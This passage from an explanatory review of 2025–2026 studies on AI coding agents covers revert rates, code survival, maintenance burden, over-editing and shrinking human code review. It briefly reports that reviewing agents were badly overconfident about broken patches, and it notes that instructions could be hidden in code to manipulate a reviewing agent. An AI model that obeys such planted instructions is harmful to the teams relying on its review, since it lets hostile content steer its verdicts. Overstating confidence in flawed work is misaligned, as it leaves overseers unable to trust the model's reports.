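The table doesn't show that Codex wrote better code, because developers chose which agent to use for each task and may have given Codex simpler ones. The projects also differed. The human pull requests came from 810 projects in which agents had opened only 9,750 pull requests, so many of the 17,756 from Codex must have come from other projects. The search for revert messages could also count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses faults that developers fixed without mentioning a revert.

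The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that newer versions have since replaced. They include only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, now one of the most widely used agents.

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, such as passwords written into the program. They appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code that could match. As with the Semgrep warnings in the SWE-chat data, a match doesn't confirm a vulnerability.

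Size has the opposite effect on churn, which Kraishan calculated as

churn = 100 × follow-up commits / changed lines.

Churn is measured relative to the size of a change, so two follow-up commits give a 50-line change a churn of 4 and a 500-line change a churn of 0.4. Claude Code had the lowest median churn of any group, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were large, which would produce a low figure even if developers edited its files just as often.

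Review effort varied widely among the agents. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The review data don't cover pull requests written by people, so they can't show whether agents' code takes more effort to review than human code.

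### Why a low revert rate can mislead

A team can revert only the faults it finds. Let q be the share of changes that are faulty and d the share of those that the team finds and reverts. The revert rate is qd, and the share of changes that are faulty and stay in the software is q(1 − d). Here are two invented teams that each merge 1,000 changes.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 150 |
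| Share of faults found | 60% | 30% |
| Changes reverted | 60 (6%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Faulty changes left in the software | 40 | 105 |

Team B has the lower revert rate but more than twice as many remaining faults. It could lower its revert rate further by checking even less.

The figures for Codex have the same problem. Kraishan's data contain reviews for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Some reviews may be missing from the data, but if developers did examine Codex's work less, they may also have found fewer of its faults.

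A random audit can tell the two teams apart. Team A has 40 faulty changes among the 940 it has not reverted, and Team B has 105 among 955. If each team closely examines a random 100 of these changes and catches every fault, Team A should find about 4 faulty changes and Team B about 11.

### Survival depends on how researchers measure it

Published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same code in 88 ways to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the studies' methods. Their data contain 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects in the first seven months of 2025. They followed the lines until the end of that year.

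They compared agents with people using a hazard ratio:

HR = rate at which agent lines are modified / rate at which human lines are modified.

Each rate covers only lines that have not yet been modified. A ratio of 0.8 means that at any given moment an agent's line is 20% less likely to be modified than a human's.

Devin's results depended heavily on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. The table shows the conclusions from 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across all projects.

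| Assumption about the data | Devin's code modified sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines in the same pull request are related | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Lines in the same project are related | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The last assumption is the most realistic. A commit that reformats a project and changes 5,000 of Devin's lines is one event, but the first method counts it as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. Rahman and colleagues found no difference in any of the 22 analyses when they compared code only within the same projects and allowed for related lines. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and people's, so the comparison could have missed differences smaller than about threefold.

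Other choices also had large effects. A simple tracker that follows lines by their position can mistake a moved line for a modified one, because adding a line at the top of a file shifts everything below it. In a hand-checked sample, about 36% of the changes this tracker reported were real, compared with 99% for one that follows the line itself. Including copied third-party code and automatically generated files raised the share of human lines modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, mostly because of one large bundled file. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up raised Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70, because it removed the pull requests merged later, which contained most of Devin's lines.

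The results for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as a group were more consistent. In 44 analyses that treated lines in the same project as related, the agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24, showed no clear difference in 19 and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounted for most of this advantage.

Rahman and colleagues also reran Kraishan's churn comparison on their own data. Copilot again had lower churn than people, but Claude Code did not. After they accounted for differences between projects, no agent differed significantly from people.

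The apparent reasons for modifications also depended on the method used to classify them. With simple keyword rules, developers appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code. Labels from three language models showed no such difference and agreed much better with human labels. After correction for the models' errors, about a quarter of modifications fixed defects, both in agents' code and in human code.

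Human developers did most of the later work of maintaining agents' code, a result that held under every method. They made 87.7% of the commits that modified it.

### Do agents' changes make later work harder?

Survival doesn't show how difficult the next change will be. For a direct test, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once on code containing the agent's own. The agent, instructions and tests were the same both times. The cost of building on the agent's work is the average of

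Y_A − Y_D,

where Y_A is 1 if the agent succeeds on its own earlier code and 0 if it fails, and Y_D is the same for the developers' code.

Across five coding systems and two models, agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required passing the tests from earlier tasks. The next table divides the 1,996 pairs of runs by the state of the agent's code at the start.

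| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails tests from an earlier task | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is so low partly because the agent had to repair old failures that nobody had told it about. Its success rate on the new tasks themselves was also 7.6 percentage points lower. In one project, an agent split text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, so it failed its first task. When the next task needed similar code, it reused the faulty method and failed again.

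When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code, which supports running every earlier test after each change. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this because the tests were hidden from them, and no developer was there to correct them. Building on an agent's code may therefore cause fewer problems in a supervised project that keeps its tests.

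The conclusion applies only to agents working through three short tasks. It doesn't show that a person would find the code equally easy to understand, or that problems wouldn't build up over dozens of changes.

### The parse_crontab case

In a case from Pan and colleagues, an agent's change passed its tests but caused a problem two tasks later. The project, parse_crontab, is a Python library that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make it work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function that older programs use to count through numbers. Python 3 uses `range` instead.

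The project's developer added a short definition at the top so that `xrange` would mean `range` throughout the file. The developer also defined `_number_types`, a name for the kinds of number the file accepts. The agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, replaced the old terms only inside the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first and second tasks.

Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and `_number_types`. In the third task, the agent had to make the library accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it built on the developer's version, but when it built on its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because the two names were undefined in code unrelated to Sundays.

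The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because the later code relied on definitions that existed only in the developer's version. A person extending the agent's version would probably have seen the error at once and written `range`. Still, the agent had fixed only one function when asked to make the whole library work with Python 3. A reviewer could have found the problem by searching the rest of the file for other terms that Python 3 doesn't support.

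### Edits that the task did not need

Agents' patches can also contain too much. To measure this, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, divided each into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and removed one block at a time. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. In symbols, block u has the score

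n(u) = 1 − O(S without u),

where S is the finished code and O is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A needed block therefore scores 1, and the average score of a patch is the share of its blocks that are needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of mostly small bug fixes, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61% of the agents' extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a maintainer may welcome. The added tests caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted in the code, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

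For program code alone, 88.7% of the blocks in an average agent patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Under a stricter check, which also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, agents scored 4.5 points below developers. That check used the developers' patches as its reference, so it may have favoured developers. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, agents and developers scored about the same under the ordinary tests, at 79.7% and 78.5%. Program code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits on those tasks.

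A block of code counts as unneeded if the tests pass without it, but it may still be harmful or useful. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error. A permission check would also count as unneeded if no test covered it.

Telling agents to clean up after debugging would remove little of the unneeded code, since only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging. Most came from the fix itself. Automatic removal is risky. When Goel and colleagues removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the visible tests, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks turned out to be needed, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. When agents reviewed their own patches instead, about 66% of the blocks they picked were unneeded,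 but they found only 36% of the unneeded code. A reasonable compromise is to have the agent list the blocks it could remove and let the developer decide.

### Can human review keep up?

Deciding which edits to keep takes a reviewer's time, and agents increase the number of changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

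Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, 1.46-fold, to AI after removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month.

The number of pull requests the company received grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

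| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers handled more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the company may have found fewer faults because there were fewer human reviews. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

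*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar results from a broader analysis of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the median rate for those with such signs was 8.1 points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. He et al. likewise found that people were no less likely to review AI-written pull requests than others by the same author in the same month. The main cause of the lower review rates is therefore probably the volume of changes, not a tendency to accept AI code without review.

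Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. Agents' pull requests in open-source projects may have merged faster only because the tasks were smaller and better defined. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests from people without any explicit review. They approved those from contributors with little ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

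### The proposal to replace human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most code review, for three reasons. First, agents can do a reviewer's job of finding defects, enforcing style and explaining changes to colleagues, and do it at lower cost. Second, requiring people to review the code that agents write is unsustainable, because the queue grows and reviewers start approving whatever looks plausible. Third, review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and the defects that only a person would catch are becoming rarer. People would still review high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

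The results from He and colleagues support the part of Monperrus's argument about the queue, and Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that human reviewers are also fallible. But Monperrus's paper contains no new experiment, and its evidence for the other parts is weaker. It relies heavily on agents' success at fixing bugs in benchmarks, which is a different skill from recognising bad code. Goel and colleagues also cite a study in which maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests.

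The most direct evidence against the proposal is Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, in which reviewing agents were badly overconfident about broken patches. Monperrus acknowledges that agents may approve defects without comment and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, but the three models in Kaddour's experiment were usually wrong even when they agreed. Current agents that can run good tests may do better, but a team would still need to check their agreement against known defects before relying on it.

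A reviewing agent may also miss cases where the coding agent violated a constraint or misread a request, which often only the developer can recognise. Security is another problem, because someone could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

Monperrus proposes that agents call in a person when they are uncertain or the risk is high. Uncertainty is an unreliable trigger if the agents are overconfident. A safer rule is based on what the change affects. In the billing project, a person would review every change to payments, permissions or stored data, however confident the agent was, along with a random sample of the other changes. Agents could review every change first.

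### What a team should record

Suppose the billing agent's refund fix goes wrong for customers who pay in two currencies, and a developer repairs it six weeks later with a new commit. The revert rate doesn't change because the repair isn't a revert, and the team will learn nothing about the original correction unless someone links the repair to it. A useful record for each change would therefore include links to later repairs.

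| What to record | What the team can learn |
|---|---|
| The agent, model version, type of task and number of changed lines | Whether it is comparing similar work |
| Each correction, and whether the agent repaired, rolled back or restarted | Which responses lead to fewer later faults |
| Whether a person read the change, and for how long | Whether a low fault count reflects good code or little checking |
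| Later reverts and fixes, each with its reason and a link to the original change | How many known faults got through, including those nobody reverted |
| The results of all earlier tests after each merge | Whether agents are leaving failures for the next task |
| The findings of a random audit | How many faults nobody has noticed |

The team should choose its follow-up period and define a fault before looking at the results. Ninety days is a reasonable start, but the team should compare only changes that have been merged for the full period. Comparing changes within the same project keeps the team from blaming an agent for the project's difficulty.

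If developers save a correction method for the hardest problems, even a complete record won't show that it works. A fair test assigns the method at random. For example, when a team could either roll back an agent's error with a note or ask the agent to repair the existing code, the developer could toss a coin to choose.

Such a test needs more cases than many teams expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of changes with a later fault under the two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

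n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 changes per method, which could occupy a small team for a year or more. A more frequent outcome gives an answer sooner. If developers currently have to repeat 40% of their corrections, about 80 cases per method are enough to detect a fall to 20%. Fewer repeated corrections would not prove that the software has fewer hidden faults, so the team would still need the audit.
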